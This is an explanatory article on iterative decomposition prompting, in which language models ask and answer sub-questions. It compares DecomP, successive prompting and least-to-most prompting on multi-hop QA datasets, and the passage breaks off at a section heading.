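# Iterative decomposition: prompting language models to ask and answer sub-questions before the final answer

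## What iterative decomposition is

Iterative decomposition is a way of prompting a large language model to answer questions that it tends to get wrong in a single attempt. The model generates a smaller question, answers it, and uses that answer to generate the next one, until it can answer the original question. Researchers developed the technique's present form in 2022 and 2023, under names such as Decomposed Prompting and successive prompting, though the idea of breaking a question into parts is much older in the field.

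Much of the research uses multi-hop questions, whose answers require combining two or more facts. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) gives a short example: "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" Answering it requires knowing that Sam Nujoma was the first President and that Hifikepunye Pohamba succeeded him. The question doesn't name Nujoma, who links the two facts. Researchers call an unnamed link like this the bridge entity.

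### From one prompt to several

A prompt is the text a user gives a model. According to *A Communication Theory Perspective on Prompting Engineering Methods for Large Language Models* (Song, He and colleagues, 2023), it usually contains a role for the model, background, the task, the desired format of the answer and, optionally, a few examples. That paper calls the background "context". Papers on decomposition tend to use the word more broadly, for all the text available to the model during one call, including what it has already written in that call. Every model has a maximum context length, called its context window. The GPT-3 models used in *Recursion of Thought* (Lee and Kim, 2023) had a window of 2,048 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 1,500 English words.

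The simplest way to ask a model the Namibia question is direct prompting, in which the user asks for the answer and the model returns a name. In few-shot prompting, the user also adds a few worked examples above the question ("Who succeeded the first Chancellor of West Germany? Ludwig Erhard") to show the model what to do. This involves no training, since the examples are only in the context and are absent from the next call unless the user includes them again.

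Chain of thought adds reasoning to the examples. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave models a few examples that spelled out "a series of intermediate reasoning steps" before the answer, and the models then wrote out their own steps. With eight such examples, Google's PaLM model reached the highest accuracy recorded until then on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. For the Namibia question, a chain of thought might be "The first President of Namibia was Sam Nujoma. Hifikepunye Pohamba succeeded Sam Nujoma. So the answer is Hifikepunye Pohamba." The model writes all of this in one continuous output, so chain of thought, like direct prompting, is a form of single-pass prompting, in which one call to the model returns the final answer.

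Iterative decomposition spreads the work over several calls. In a typical arrangement, a decomposer, which may be a separate model or just a separate prompt, receives the Namibia question and generates "Who was the first President of Namibia?" A handler, which is the prompt, model or program responsible for that kind of sub-question, returns "Sam Nujoma". The controller, which is ordinary code, adds the pair to the decomposer's context and calls the decomposer again. It then generates "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?", and a handler returns "Hifikepunye Pohamba". At the next call, the decomposer signals that there are no more sub-questions. This takes five calls, while single-pass prompting takes one, but each call handles only one simple step, and the controller can send a sub-question to a search engine or a calculator instead of to the model.

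### Asking as you go and planning ahead

Li, Leung and Shen (2024), in *Towards Goal-oriented Prompt Engineering for Large Language Models*, reviewed 50 studies of prompting and put them into a common vocabulary. The main question is the goal, each smaller question is a sub-goal, and its answer is a sub-goal result. Iterative decomposition, in their account, generates a sub-goal, gets the result, and repeats the process with knowledge of both. They contrast it with "plan-then-execute" methods, here plan-first decomposition, which write out the whole sequence of sub-goals before any result comes in. (Some systems also hand the planning to conventional planning software, and use the language model only to translate.)

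For the Namibia question, a planner can write "Who succeeded the person in answer 1?" without knowing who that person is. The difference is clearer in another MuSiQue question, "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" Giles died in Belfast, Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling. The middle sub-question in the dataset is "What part of the UK is Belfast located in?", and nobody could write it without already having the answer "Belfast". A plan-first method has to use a vaguer sub-question, such as "What country is that place in?", which may not fit the place that turns up.

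The survey's formula leaves out this distinction. Li and colleagues write the probability of a sub-goal gᵢ as Pr(gᵢ | G), which depends only on the goal G. That is roughly right for a plan-first method. In iterative decomposition, every earlier question and answer can change the next question, so the term should be Pr(gᵢ | G, g₁, r₁, …, gᵢ₋₁, rᵢ₋₁), where r stands for the results.

*The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, gives least-to-most prompting as an example of a plan-first method. In its description, the model solves its sub-problems in order, and each response is added to the prompt. The method can look iterative because earlier answers help with later ones, but the model doesn't change its original list of questions.

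Li and colleagues also count chain of thought as iterative decomposition, because a model generating text token by token bases each step on the ones before. That description is accurate, but including chain of thought stretches the category, because the model writes a plain chain of thought in one call. Nothing outside the model can correct a step, look up a fact or do a calculation before the next step appears. The same is true of Self-ask, whose template gets the model to write all its follow-up questions and answers in one call.

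The survey names Decomposed Prompting (DecomP), successive prompting and Recursion of Thought as explicit cases of iterative decomposition, and describes all three as repeatedly prompting a model to ask follow-up sub-questions for background knowledge. That description fits only part of this work. Khot, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposed Prompting*, did fetch background knowledge for some questions, but they also had the model reverse lists and pick letters out of names, which requires no lookup. Dua, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Successive Prompting for Decomposing Complex Questions*, supplied passages that already contained the facts.

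Recursion of Thought fits worst. Lee and Kim fine-tuned their models, training them further on worked solutions, and tested them on eight arithmetic and algorithmic tasks, such as long multiplication and the knapsack problem, where outside facts don't help. *The Prompt Report* says that prompting alone could do the same job, but Lee and Kim had tried several prompting techniques with GPT-3 and could not get satisfactory accuracy. The three methods share the loop of generating a sub-question, getting its answer and continuing from there.

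### The compositionality gap

A model may answer every sub-question correctly and still get the whole question wrong. Li and colleagues report this observation, which motivates these methods. Press and colleagues documented it in the GPT-3 family in 2022 and called it the compositionality gap. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the gap as the proportion of examples for which a model gets x → f(x) and f(x) → g(f(x)) right but x → g(f(x)) wrong. In the Namibia case, x is Namibia, f(x) is its first President, and g(f(x)) is that President's successor.

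Small models still show the gap. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a test of three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 two-hop chains. The models answered 19 or 20 of the first hops and all 20 of the second hops, but only 11 to 14 of the combined questions, depending on the model and the wording. When they failed, they typically answered with the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. Twenty chains is a small sample, and the size of the gap varies with the setting. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) reports a rate of up to 18% for such failures.

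Missing knowledge cannot be the whole explanation. In an experiment in *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the prompt contained every fact needed: three birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another. It ended with a question about a birth year. Even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training, no model reliably beat random guessing, which would be right a third of the time. The best reached about 50% accuracy, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also included about 500 tokens of unrelated text. Asking first who was born in the same year as the person would split the problem into two one-hop questions. Larger models with more training may well do better, according to the paper, so these results don't show how the strongest models of 2026 behave.

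A model may answer a sub-question correctly once and then get it wrong when the wording changes. *Composition Collapse* (2026) argues that the usual measure of the gap therefore mixes two failures, unstable knowledge of the facts and an inability to combine them. To separate them, the paper first checks that a model answers consistently across paraphrases. The distinction matters because decomposition can help a model combine facts but has no obvious way to make its knowledge of them more stable.

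To explain the gap, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies of models' internal workings that found that a model often retrieves the bridge entity correctly, but its later layers then fail to use it. Writing "Sam Nujoma" into the context avoids this failure because the name becomes part of the input for what follows. A chain of thought also writes the name down, so the gap is a good reason to make the intermediate answer explicit but a much weaker reason to make separate calls.

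### Question decomposition before 2022

Researchers were breaking questions into parts well before they prompted large models to do it. Talmor and Berant (2018) and Min and colleagues (2019) trained models to split a complex question into pieces of its own wording. In *Break It Down*, Wolfson, Geva and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers decompose 83,978 questions about texts, images and databases into a standard format called QDMR (Question Decomposition Meaning Representation). Each step performs one of 13 operations and can refer to earlier steps by number. For example, "How many states border Colorado?" becomes "Return Colorado", "Return border states of #1" and "Return the number of #2". This is plan-first decomposition because the workers wrote the steps without needing any of the answers. Combining the decompositions with a reading-comprehension model still raised F1 (explained below)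 from 43.3 to 52.4 on multi-hop questions. Producing the decompositions automatically was harder, and a model trained to do it got 54% right.

The iterative loop goes back at least to *Text Modular Networks* (Khot, Khashabi and colleagues, 2020), which trained a "next-question generator". The generator takes the complex question and all sub-questions and answers so far, then outputs the next sub-question and the name of the model that should answer it. For example, given a passage and the question of how many years the services sector took to rebound, the system asked what year the sector rebounded (2003) and when it started to take a dip (2002), then passed both years to a calculator program, which returned 1. The original question doesn't mention a dip, so a system that could only split the question into pieces could not have produced that step. Training required no human-written decompositions,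 but it did require rules for guessing the likely intermediate answers, and the system covered only five classes of reasoning. DecomP later kept the loop and replaced the training with few-shot prompts.

### Datasets and scores

The experiments repeatedly use four datasets. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) has 112,779 questions that crowd workers wrote from pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. Some link the two paragraphs through a bridge entity, while others compare two things. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, generated the 192,606 questions in 2WikiMultihopQA from templates, using Wikipedia and the database Wikidata. Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue's roughly 25,000 questions, which take two to four hops, by joining single-hop questions. Unlike questions in the other datasets, each of the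 96,567 questions in *DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019) concerns a single passage and requires operations such as counting, sorting or arithmetic.

The same question can be much easier or harder depending on the text supplied with it. HotpotQA has one setting in which the model gets ten paragraphs, two of them relevant, and another in which the system must find the relevant paragraphs in all of Wikipedia. Finding passages this way and adding them to the context is called retrieval. In closed-book answering, the model gets no passages and has to answer from what it learned in training.

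Some questions in these sets need only one hop. Trivedi and colleagues give the example of a HotpotQA question about the satirical novel for which the writer of *Armageddon in Retrospect* is best known. The reader is supposed to identify the writer as Kurt Vonnegut first, but only one person in the supplied paragraphs is known for a satirical novel, so a model can skip that step and still be right. They filtered out questions with such shortcuts for MuSiQue, and a model that handles only single hops scores 30 F1 points lower there than on earlier sets. Ho and colleagues found that a single-hop model could solve 154,878 of their own 192,606 questions, so they put all of those into the training set and kept harder ones for testing. A gain on MuSiQue is therefore better evidence of combining facts than a gain on HotpotQA, but researchers still use both. *KGCaRe* (2026), for example, reports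 results on 500 HotpotQA questions.

Two scores for short answers also recur, and both go back to Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*. Suppose a model answers the Namibia question with "the politician Hifikepunye Pohamba" and the reference answer is "Hifikepunye Pohamba". Both scores ignore articles and punctuation, which leaves three words against two. Exact match is all-or-nothing, so this answer gets 0. F1 measures word overlap. Two of the three words in the answer are in the reference (a precision of 2/3), and both words of the reference are in the answer (a recall of 1), which gives

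F1 = 2 × (2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8.

Papers average these scores over all questions and usually report them out of 100. DROP uses a stricter F1 that gives no credit to an answer with the wrong number, even if other words match. If the reference is "43 yards", the answer "39 yards" would normally score 0.5 for the shared word, but it scores 0 on DROP.

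## How the next sub-question is generated

Decomposed Prompting (DecomP), successive prompting and least-to-most prompting all use a few worked examples to show a model how to break up a question. They differ in when the model writes each sub-question and what its context contains at that point. DecomP and successive prompting are iterative, while least-to-most prompting is a plan-first method.

### DecomP's prompting program

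Khot and colleagues treat a decomposition as a small program. For a question Q, the program has the form

P = ((f₁, Q₁, A₁), …, (fₖ, Qₖ, Aₖ)).

Each Qᵢ is a sub-question, fᵢ is the name of the handler that should answer it, and Aᵢ is the answer. The last answer, Aₖ, is also the answer to Q. The decomposer writes the sub-questions and chooses the handlers, and the handlers supply the answers, so the program is complete only after it has run.

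Their illustration is the instruction "Concatenate the first letter of every word in 'Jack Ryan' using spaces".

| Step | Handler | Sub-question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | split | What are the words in "Jack Ryan"? | Jack, Ryan |
| 2 | str_pos, with foreach | What is the first letter of #1? | J, R |
| 3 | merge | Concatenate #2 with spaces | J R |
| 4 | none | [EOQ] | |

At the start, the decomposer's context contains a few finished programs for other questions, followed by the new question. The decomposer writes the first sub-question and tags it "split". The controller reads the tag and sends the sub-question to the split handler (here a separate prompt with its own examples of splitting text). It then adds the answer to the decomposer's context and calls the decomposer again.

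In the second sub-question, "#1" stands for the first answer. Normally the controller pastes that answer into the text. With the foreach operator, it instead inserts one list item at a time, so the str_pos handler receives "What is the first letter of Jack?" and "What is the first letter of Ryan?" in separate calls. The controller collects the two letters into a new list, which becomes #2. (A variant, foreach_merge, also removes duplicates, which helps with questions such as which awards a group of films won.) On its fourth call the decomposer writes [EOQ], for "end of questions", and the controller returns the latest answer, "J R". A two-word name therefore takes eight model calls, four to the decomposer and four to the handlers.

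The foreach operator is a convenience, since scores on this task were exactly the same when Khot and colleagues had the decomposer write out every question itself. For "Augusta Ada King", it generated a question about the last letter of "Augusta", then one for "Ada", then one for "King". The operator can't skip an item but needs a properly formatted list, whereas a model can process a badly formatted one but may leave out a name, repeat one or change the order.

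The decomposer doesn't need the text that the question is about. In tests on CommaQA, a set of synthetic questions about invented films and awards, only the handlers received the passage, while the decomposer worked from the question and the answers so far.

DecomP also cannot retract a sub-question. At each step it follows the model's most likely continuation, and whatever the decomposer writes stays in its context. The earlier Text Modular Networks searched several possible decompositions before choosing one.

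### Successive prompting and its changing examples

Dua and colleagues designed successive prompting for DROP, where every question comes with a passage. Write p for the passage and x for the passage and question together. Step k then takes two calls to the language model L:

qₖ ← L(x, q₁, a₁, …, qₖ₋₁, aₖ₋₁, D)

aₖ ← L(p, qₖ, E)

The first call generates the sub-question qₖ and the second answers it. D is a set of examples showing how other questions continued at the same step, and E is a set of simple questions with their passages and answers.

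The second call doesn't include the main question or any earlier answer, so qₖ has to contain whatever the model needs from them. DecomP's controller can paste in the value of #1, but in successive prompting the decomposer has to write the value into qₖ itself.

For the question "Who kicked the longest field goal in the first half?", the decomposer first generates a sub-question requesting all the field goals in the first half, and the answer is "12-yard, 42-yard and 33-yard". The second sub-question repeats the whole list: "What is the largest value in: 12-yard, 42-yard and 33-yard?" The answer, "42-yard", goes into the third sub-question, "Who kicked the 42-yard field goal?", and the model returns "Matt Bryant". On the next call, the decomposer outputs a fixed phrase that ends the loop, "There are no more questions left to ask", followed by the final answer. Unlike DecomP, which returns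 the last handler's output, successive prompting has the decomposer generate the final answer.

The examples in D and E change from call to call. Dua and colleagues annotated 300 DROP questions with decompositions by hand, and some of their experiments added synthetic examples. Their model, GPT-J, has room for six examples per prompt, so the system chooses them using two indexes. One stores partial decompositions, with an entry for every step of every annotated question. The system searches it with the main question and the step number. At step 2, it finds similar questions whose first sub-question has been answered, together with the second sub-question that followed. The other index stores all the simple questions and their answers, and the system searches it with the sub-question it has just generated.

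Retrieving examples for each sub-question makes better use of a small set of annotations. A question about touchdown passes and one about crowd sizes look unrelated, but both may involve finding the largest number in a list. Successive prompting can retrieve one as an example for the other when it reaches that sub-question, while a chain-of-thought prompt that retrieves examples once, using the main question, would probably miss it.

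The lookup can also mislead the model because it compares only the questions, not the passages. DROP has questions such as "How many people were not Germans, in terms of percentage?", which require subtracting a percentage from 100. According to Dua and colleagues, the word "not" tends to retrieve examples of this kind even when the question requires something else. One of their examples is "How many of the personnel were not civil servants?" Of 2,234 personnel, 1,176 were civil servants, so the answer is 1,058. The decomposer first repeated the main question and got 1,176. It then asked for the difference between 100 and 1,176, and the final answer was 1,111.

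### Least-to-most prompting

Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, have the model write all the sub-questions before it answers any of them. It writes the list in one call, from a prompt that contains examples of decomposition and the new question. It then answers the sub-questions in order, one call at a time. Each of these prompts contains fixed examples of how to solve sub-questions, the sub-questions answered so far with their answers, and the next sub-question. The original question goes at the end of the list, so the last call gives the final answer.

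One DROP question asks how many cars Buick built between 1904 and 1905. The model generated sub-questions for the number built in 1904 (37) and in 1905 (750), then returned to the original question and added the two to get 787. A fixed plan is enough here because the question names both years and neither sub-question depends on the other's answer.

A plan can also work when each step depends on the one before, as long as the steps follow a regular pattern. To join the last letters of "think, machine, learning", the model first lists "think", then "think, machine", then all three words. The answer for "think, machine" is "ke", and the next step only has to add a "g". Given one example with two words and one with three, GPT-3 wrote these lists without error for inputs of up to 12 words.

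The method doesn't always use separate calls. For GSM8K math problems, the paper's main prompt has the model write the sub-questions and their solutions in one output, which is single-pass prompting as defined here.

### When a fixed plan is enough

American football questions make the two approaches easy to compare. For "How many yards was Dan Carpenter's longest field goal?", an example plan from Zhou and colleagues has one sub-question, "What were all Dan Carpenter's field goals?", followed by the original question. A similar plan for the Matt Bryant question could list the field goals in the first half, then ask who kicked the longest. The last call would have to find both the largest number and the kicker, which should be easy with the list and the passage in the context. But a planner couldn't write "Who kicked the 42-yard field goal?" without first answering the earlier sub-questions.

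A placeholder, such as "answer 2" in "Who kicked the field goal in answer 2?", avoids much of this problem. DecomP's sub-questions for "Jack Ryan" use placeholders wherever they need an earlier answer, so a planner could have written all of them in advance.

A method can make a separate call for each sub-question without choosing that sub-question based on the previous answer. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) gives models a fixed, correct decomposition of each question, with placeholders in the later steps. In its "incremental" condition, the model answers one step per call, and the earlier answers fill the placeholders. This tests whether separate calls help, but not whether a model can work out what to ask.

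A placeholder fails when the answer doesn't fit the form the plan allowed for. *Dep-Search* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) includes a run of its search system on a question asking for the population of the city whose university gave the 2023 Nobel laureate in physics a PhD. The model planned four steps, the second being to find where "the winner from (1)" had studied. But three people shared the prize. The model continued with Anne L'Huillier, whose university happened to appear in the passage it had found, and gave the population of Paris. Although the question wrongly implied a single winner, a decomposer that wrote its second sub-question after seeing three names could have asked about each of them.

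Sometimes the answer to one sub-question also determines how many more are needed. One of the synthetic questions from Dua and colleagues asks which venue had the most opponents. The first sub-question asks for the venues, and later ones ask for the list and number of opponents at each. A planner without something like DecomP's foreach can't determine how many of these later questions to write until it has the list of venues.

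Wording matters most when a search engine handles the sub-question, because "the performer" or "that city" gives it very little to match. *DeFT-RAG* (Kang and Li, 2026) describes a question about where Greyhound buses leave from in the city where the performer of *Darlings* formed. *Darlings* is an album by Kevin Drew, whose band formed in Toronto. LogicRAG, a system that plans its sub-questions, searched for the city where "the performer" formed before identifying the performer, and retrieved passages about bands from other cities. In another case, the question was about the guitarist on the *Top Gun* theme, but LogicRAG planned a sub-question about the composer's record label and answered with the owner of the wrong label.

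A system can instead rewrite a sub-question once the missing name is available, but it doesn't always get the name right. *Don't Lose Entities from Retrieval to Generation* (Lee and Lim, 2026) cites an average success rate of 79.3% for ChainRAG, which rewrites its sub-questions this way.

Kang and Li avoid rewriting by generating one complete sub-question at a time:

qₜ₊₁ = LLM_sub(Q, Fₜ)

Q is the original question and Fₜ is a table of the sub-questions and answers so far. This is close to DecomP's loop, but it also requires every sub-question to name the things it asks about, as in "Where does the North Sea meet the Atlantic?" rather than "Where does that sea meet the Atlantic?" Successive prompting imposes much the same requirement, since its answering call receives only the passage and the sub-question.

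The table is also meant to stop the model from losing track of facts in a long context. On the *Darlings* question, IRCoT, a system that keeps all the retrieved passages in its prompt, wrote that the band was based in Toronto but then answered with a bus terminal in Philadelphia. Kang and Li chose these cases to motivate their own system, so the cases are evidence that such errors happen but not of how common they are.

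Lee and Lim use both approaches. Their system first asks the model whether a question compares things that it names, as in "Who is older, A or B?" If so, the model writes all the sub-questions in a single call. Otherwise, it writes them one at a time. The rule is sensible but slightly too narrow. The Buick question adds two numbers and compares nothing, so the system would use the slower, one-at-a-time method, even though the question names everything needed to plan the sub-questions in advance.

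Speed is one reason to keep using fixed plans. In the pipeline of *Dissecting Agentic RAG* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B writes all the sub-questions at the start, and the system then searches for each in turn without calling the model again until the final answer. A DecomP-style loop would call the decomposer before every search.

### Keeping track of what depends on what

If a model plans ahead, it needs to identify which sub-questions depend on the answers to others. *Dep-Search* prompts the model for two to four steps and requires each step to list the numbers of the steps it relies on. The system then answers each step after the ones it relies on. Unlike least-to-most prompting, it doesn't require a plan at the start. The model can search first and plan later, as it did in the Nobel example after its first search returned nothing useful.

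Liu and colleagues compared three decomposition strategies on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. "Sequential" decomposition records no dependencies between steps, while "two-step" decomposition records them in a fixed pattern. In the third strategy, named after the QDMR format of Wolfson and colleagues, the model sets both the number of steps and the dependencies between them.

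| Strategy | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | Average | Dependencies identified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 38.2 | 39.1 | 38.7 | 0% |
| Two-step | 40.5 | 41.2 | 40.9 | 72.3% |
| QDMR | 42.8 | 43.5 | 43.2 | 81.2% |

The 0% for the sequential strategy means little, since that strategy doesn't record any dependencies. The 4.5-point gap in average score is more interesting, but it may not be very reliable, because the full system's score on 2WikiMultihopQA varies by up to 3.5 points between experiments with the same model. The paper reports 45.2 in its main results, 47.0 in a test of training settings, and 43.5 here.

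However, a separate test with the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct supports the same conclusion. Removing the QDMR-style decomposition lowered the average over seven datasets from 39.3 to 36.0, and removing the system's memory of facts it had already found lowered it to 34.0.

These results favor keeping an explicit record of the dependencies between sub-questions. They don't show whether the model should plan its sub-questions ahead or ask them as it goes, because the three strategies differ in how the model links sub-questions, not in when it writes them.

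### How large each step should be

Dua and colleagues argue that a model should answer a question directly if it can, even when the question could be broken into smaller steps. For example, "What was Barth's second field goal?" could be split into finding Barth's field goals, putting them in order and picking the second, but a model that can answer it in one step should do so. The right size for a step depends on what the model can do, and they expected this to change quickly. They allowed that newer models might not need any decomposition for the kinds of questions in their synthetic data.

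Khot and colleagues found that their GPT-3 model struggled to pick out the letter at a given position in a word, even with examples of just that task. They split this step further, so that the model first listed the letters with their positions and then chose one from the list.

A decomposer sometimes fails to break the question down. One DROP question asks how many cities a French commander named Polin laid waste to on his way to Constantinople. Least-to-most prompting produced a single sub-question for it, which was the original with its words reordered. Zhou and colleagues examined 20 failures on DROP and attributed four to bad decompositions, thirteen to wrong answers to sub-questions, and three to wrong reference answers.

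A model can still answer correctly when its sub-question just repeats the main question. When Dua and colleagues checked 50 correct answers from their few-shot system, 12% of the decompositions were wrong, mostly because the sub-question was identical to the main question. For example, the model doesn't need to decompose "Who made the longest field goal?" if the passage mentions only one field goal.

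Finding the right steps seems to be a bigger obstacle in math. Zhou and colleagues found that when a person supplied the decomposition, the model could solve almost all the GSM8K problems it had previously failed. The ability to decompose problems also doesn't carry over well from one subject to another. Examples of how to split math problems don't teach a model to split "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", so someone has to write new examples.

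Some questions are hard to split at all. Dua and colleagues give the example "Which port did the Korean immigrants leave first, Chemulpo or Veracruz?" According to the passage, the immigrants left Chemulpo in 1905, "after which" they took a train to Veracruz and then another boat. A reader gets the order from "after which", and that step is hard to turn into a simpler question.

The fine-tuned version of successive prompting used its usual method for comparisons. It generated sub-questions about when the immigrants left each port, got 1905 for both, and checked whether 1905 was less than 1905. It wasn't, so the system gave the wrong answer, "Veracruz". The few-shot version got the right answer by accident. It generated a sub-question about the year, then repeated the main question and got "Chemulpo", then generated a sub-question about whether Chemulpo was "greater than" Veracruz. A plain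 chain of thought also produced "Chemulpo", but without an explanation.

One way to choose the step size is to let the model try the whole task first. *ADaPT* (2023) does this for agents that carry out tasks in simulated environments, such as an online shop. An executor attempts the task, and a planner splits it only if the executor fails. The same rule then applies to each part, up to a maximum depth. Success rates rose in all three test environments when the maximum was raised from one level, which allows no splitting, to two, and rose again at three. The method relies on noticing failure, which is harder with factual questions because a wrong name can look as plausible as the right one.

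More recent results also suggest that splitting helps only when a task is too big for one step. *SheetMind* (2025) tested a spreadsheet-editing agent with GPT-5-mini. Decomposition raised the success rate by 6.2 percentage points on tasks with formulas, which often take several operations. On pivot tables, which the agent could create with a single command, the rate fell by 7.7 points, but that is three tasks out of 39 and could easily be chance. Overall, adding the component that splits up instructions raised the rate by 1.4 points, which isn't statistically distinguishable from zero.

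### When to stop

In both DecomP and the few-shot version of successive prompting, the decomposer decides when to stop asking sub-questions, and it can stop too early. One DROP question is "In which two quarters did Stephen Gostkowski only kick one field goal?" The successive prompting system found the quarters in which Gostkowski scored (first, second and fourth) and the lengths of the field goals (38, 24 and 21 yards). It then wrote the closing phrase and answered "38 and 24" without matching the field goals to the quarters. Dua and colleagues note that their synthetic examples didn't cover this type of question.

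The opposite risk is a loop that never ends. The fine-tuned version of successive prompting stops after ten steps even if the model hasn't produced its end marker. A limit like this prevents endless loops, but it applies whether or not the answers so far are enough.

Other systems fix the number of sub-questions in advance. According to Lee and Lim, ChainRAG assumes that every question needs two hops, which can't work for MuSiQue questions that need three or four. Their system asks the model to predict the number from the original question. This needs no training, but it shares a weakness with planning, since some steps become obvious only after an earlier answer, such as the step from Belfast to Northern Ireland in the earlier question about the currency used where Billy Giles died. DeepRAG decides after each step whether to continue, but needs fine-tuning.

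Kang and Li fine-tune a separate, smaller model to make this decision. It reads the original question and the table of answers, then estimates the probability that the answers are enough. If they aren't, the main model writes another sub-question. To avoid repetition, the system shows the main model a list of sub-questions that got no answer, and it asks for a different sub-question if a new one repeats an old one. It detects repeats by comparing the wording, so it could miss a paraphrase.

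## How sub-questions are answered and how errors spread

Splitting a question makes each step easier but creates more chances for error. Later steps depend on earlier answers, so one wrong answer can make the later ones wrong too. Whether decomposition helps depends on how much more accurately the model answers the sub-questions than the original question, and on whether anything catches its mistakes.

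### What a handler receives and returns

In DecomP, a handler receives the text of one sub-question, with any earlier answers filled in, and returns a short answer. It doesn't receive the main question or the other steps. Researchers call this separation factored decomposition. If the answer is a list, it must be in the format that the foreach operator requires.

Khot and colleagues compare handlers to functions in a software library. The decomposer needs information about what a handler does but not about how it works, so a developer can test and improve each handler separately. A handler can be a few-shot prompt, a trained model, a search engine or a calculator. It can also be another decomposer, such as str_pos, which numbers a word's letters in one step and picks the right one in another.

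A handler's prompt can be shorter and more varied than a prompt for the whole task. The split handler's four examples show how to list the words in a name, the letters in a word, the letters with their positions, and the words with their positions. Each takes only a line or two. The main decomposer and str_pos both call this handler, for different kinds of splitting. In a chain-of-thought prompt, every example works through a complete question, so showing one more way to split a word means writing out all the other steps again.

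### The k-th letter experiment

A separate prompt for each step might help simply because someone has spelled out a good procedure. Khot and colleagues tested this with a harder version of the "Jack Ryan" task, in which the model takes the letter at a given position in each word of a name and joins the letters with spaces. The main examples all used three-word names and asked for the first, fourth or last letter. The tests included names of four and five words and asked for the third letter, a position that the handlers' examples didn't cover either.

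The experiment compared four prompts on the GPT-3 model text-davinci-002. With an ordinary chain of thought, the model stated each letter directly ("The letter at position 4 of 'Herbert' is 'b'"). With a "rolled-out" chain of thought, it followed DecomP's whole procedure in one output, listing the words, numbering the letters of each, picking the right ones and joining them. The other two were a least-to-most prompt with the same detail and DecomP itself. Each test set had 100 names, and the scores are averages over three versions of each prompt.

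DecomP scored close to 100% at every name length. The chains of thought did worse, and their scores dropped further as the names got longer. The rolled-out chain of thought followed the same procedure as DecomP, so the procedure can't account for the difference between them.

The number of examples doesn't seem to explain the difference either. In the set of prompts that Khot and colleagues print in full, the rolled-out chain of thought has nine examples of picking a letter from a numbered list, while the prompt for the handler that does this job has only six. A more likely reason is that the handler's context contains only one small task. The experiment can't separate the effect of the shorter context from that of the more focused examples, because both changed at once.

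The handlers still made mistakes. One returned "c" instead of "n" when asked for the letter at position 3 in the list (N, 1), (a, 2), (n, 3), (c, 4), (y, 5). Another joined five letters correctly but left out the spaces. The rolled-out chain of thought made similar letter-picking errors more often.

### Broad and narrow handlers

Separate prompts can also fit more examples when the questions come with long passages. CommaQA's synthetic questions about films and awards come with passages that contain many irrelevant facts. GPT-3's context window was so small that Khot and colleagues had to shrink the dataset to fit even four chain-of-thought examples. Each handler's prompt held eight examples, because a single-hop question and its answer take little space and two such questions can share a passage.

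The decomposer splits the question "What awards have movies produced by people born in 1910 won?" into three sub-questions, in order: who was born in 1910, which movies those people produced, and which awards those movies received. In the coarse version of the system, a single handler answers all three, while the fine version sends each to a different handler that has examples of only that type of question.

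Both versions beat chain of thought, and the fine version was only marginally better than the coarse one, so most of the gain came from separating decomposition from answering. Someone building such a system might reasonably start with one general handler and write specialized ones only where it fails.

On a second test set, which combined facts in ways absent from the examples, chain of thought did worse than on the first, while both versions of DecomP did slightly better. New combinations don't make the task harder for a handler that gets only one hop at a time. The slight improvement occurred because this set happened to use facts that were easier to look up.

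The remaining errors were mostly wrong answers to single-hop questions. In one example, a handler was asked which movies a character called Haldron had written, and it returned two of the three. The system then looked up awards for only those two movies, so its final answer was missing one of two awards. Nothing in the later steps could have revealed the missing movie. Separate prompts also don't help when a model is too weak for the individual steps. With curie-001, a smaller GPT-3 model, both DecomP and chain of thought scored close to zero.

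### Replacing the model with a program

Some steps don't need a language model. Dua and colleagues gave successive prompting a simple calculator for counting, subtracting, finding the largest value and making comparisons. When the calculator is in use, the decomposer writes these sub-questions in a form such as "diff(2234; 1176)". The calculator parses the operation and the numbers, then returns 1058. If it can't parse a sub-question, the language model answers it.

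The calculator accounts for part of successive prompting's gain over chain of thought, but it doesn't prevent the model from choosing a calculation that makes no sense. In the earlier example about civil servants, a calculator would have correctly subtracted 100 from 1,176 to get 1,076, instead of the model's 1,111, but the answer to the question would still have been wrong.

A trained model can also be better at answering sub-questions. GPT-J, the model behind the few-shot system, struggled with sub-questions whose answers were lists, which DROP often requires. Replacing only the answering model with a fine-tuned one raised F1 from 30.8 to 40.3. Replacing only the decomposer raised it to 31.4, since better sub-questions help little if the model can't answer them.

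### When the gain is only formatting

Khot and colleagues also used a handler to fix a problem with scoring chain-of-thought answers. Programs that score math answers often look for the number after the words "answer is", so they can miss a correct answer that the model phrases differently. In one example, about how much gum someone needs for 30 days, the output ended with the correct calculation, "4 * 30 / 15 = 8 packs of gum", but the program found no answer because the expected phrase was missing.

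To solve this, they had GPT-3 read the finished chain of thought in a second call and return the answer. Accuracy rose from 36% to 50.6% on 300 questions from GSM8K, and from 78% to 95% on 200 questions from MultiArith, another set of math word problems.

These large gains come from reading the answers properly, with no change to the reasoning, so they don't show whether smaller steps help a model reason. They also cast some doubt on other comparisons. A method with a separate call for the final answer may look better than chain of thought partly because the scoring program misses some of chain of thought's correct answers. A fair test has to extract answers from both methods with equal care.

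### How errors add up

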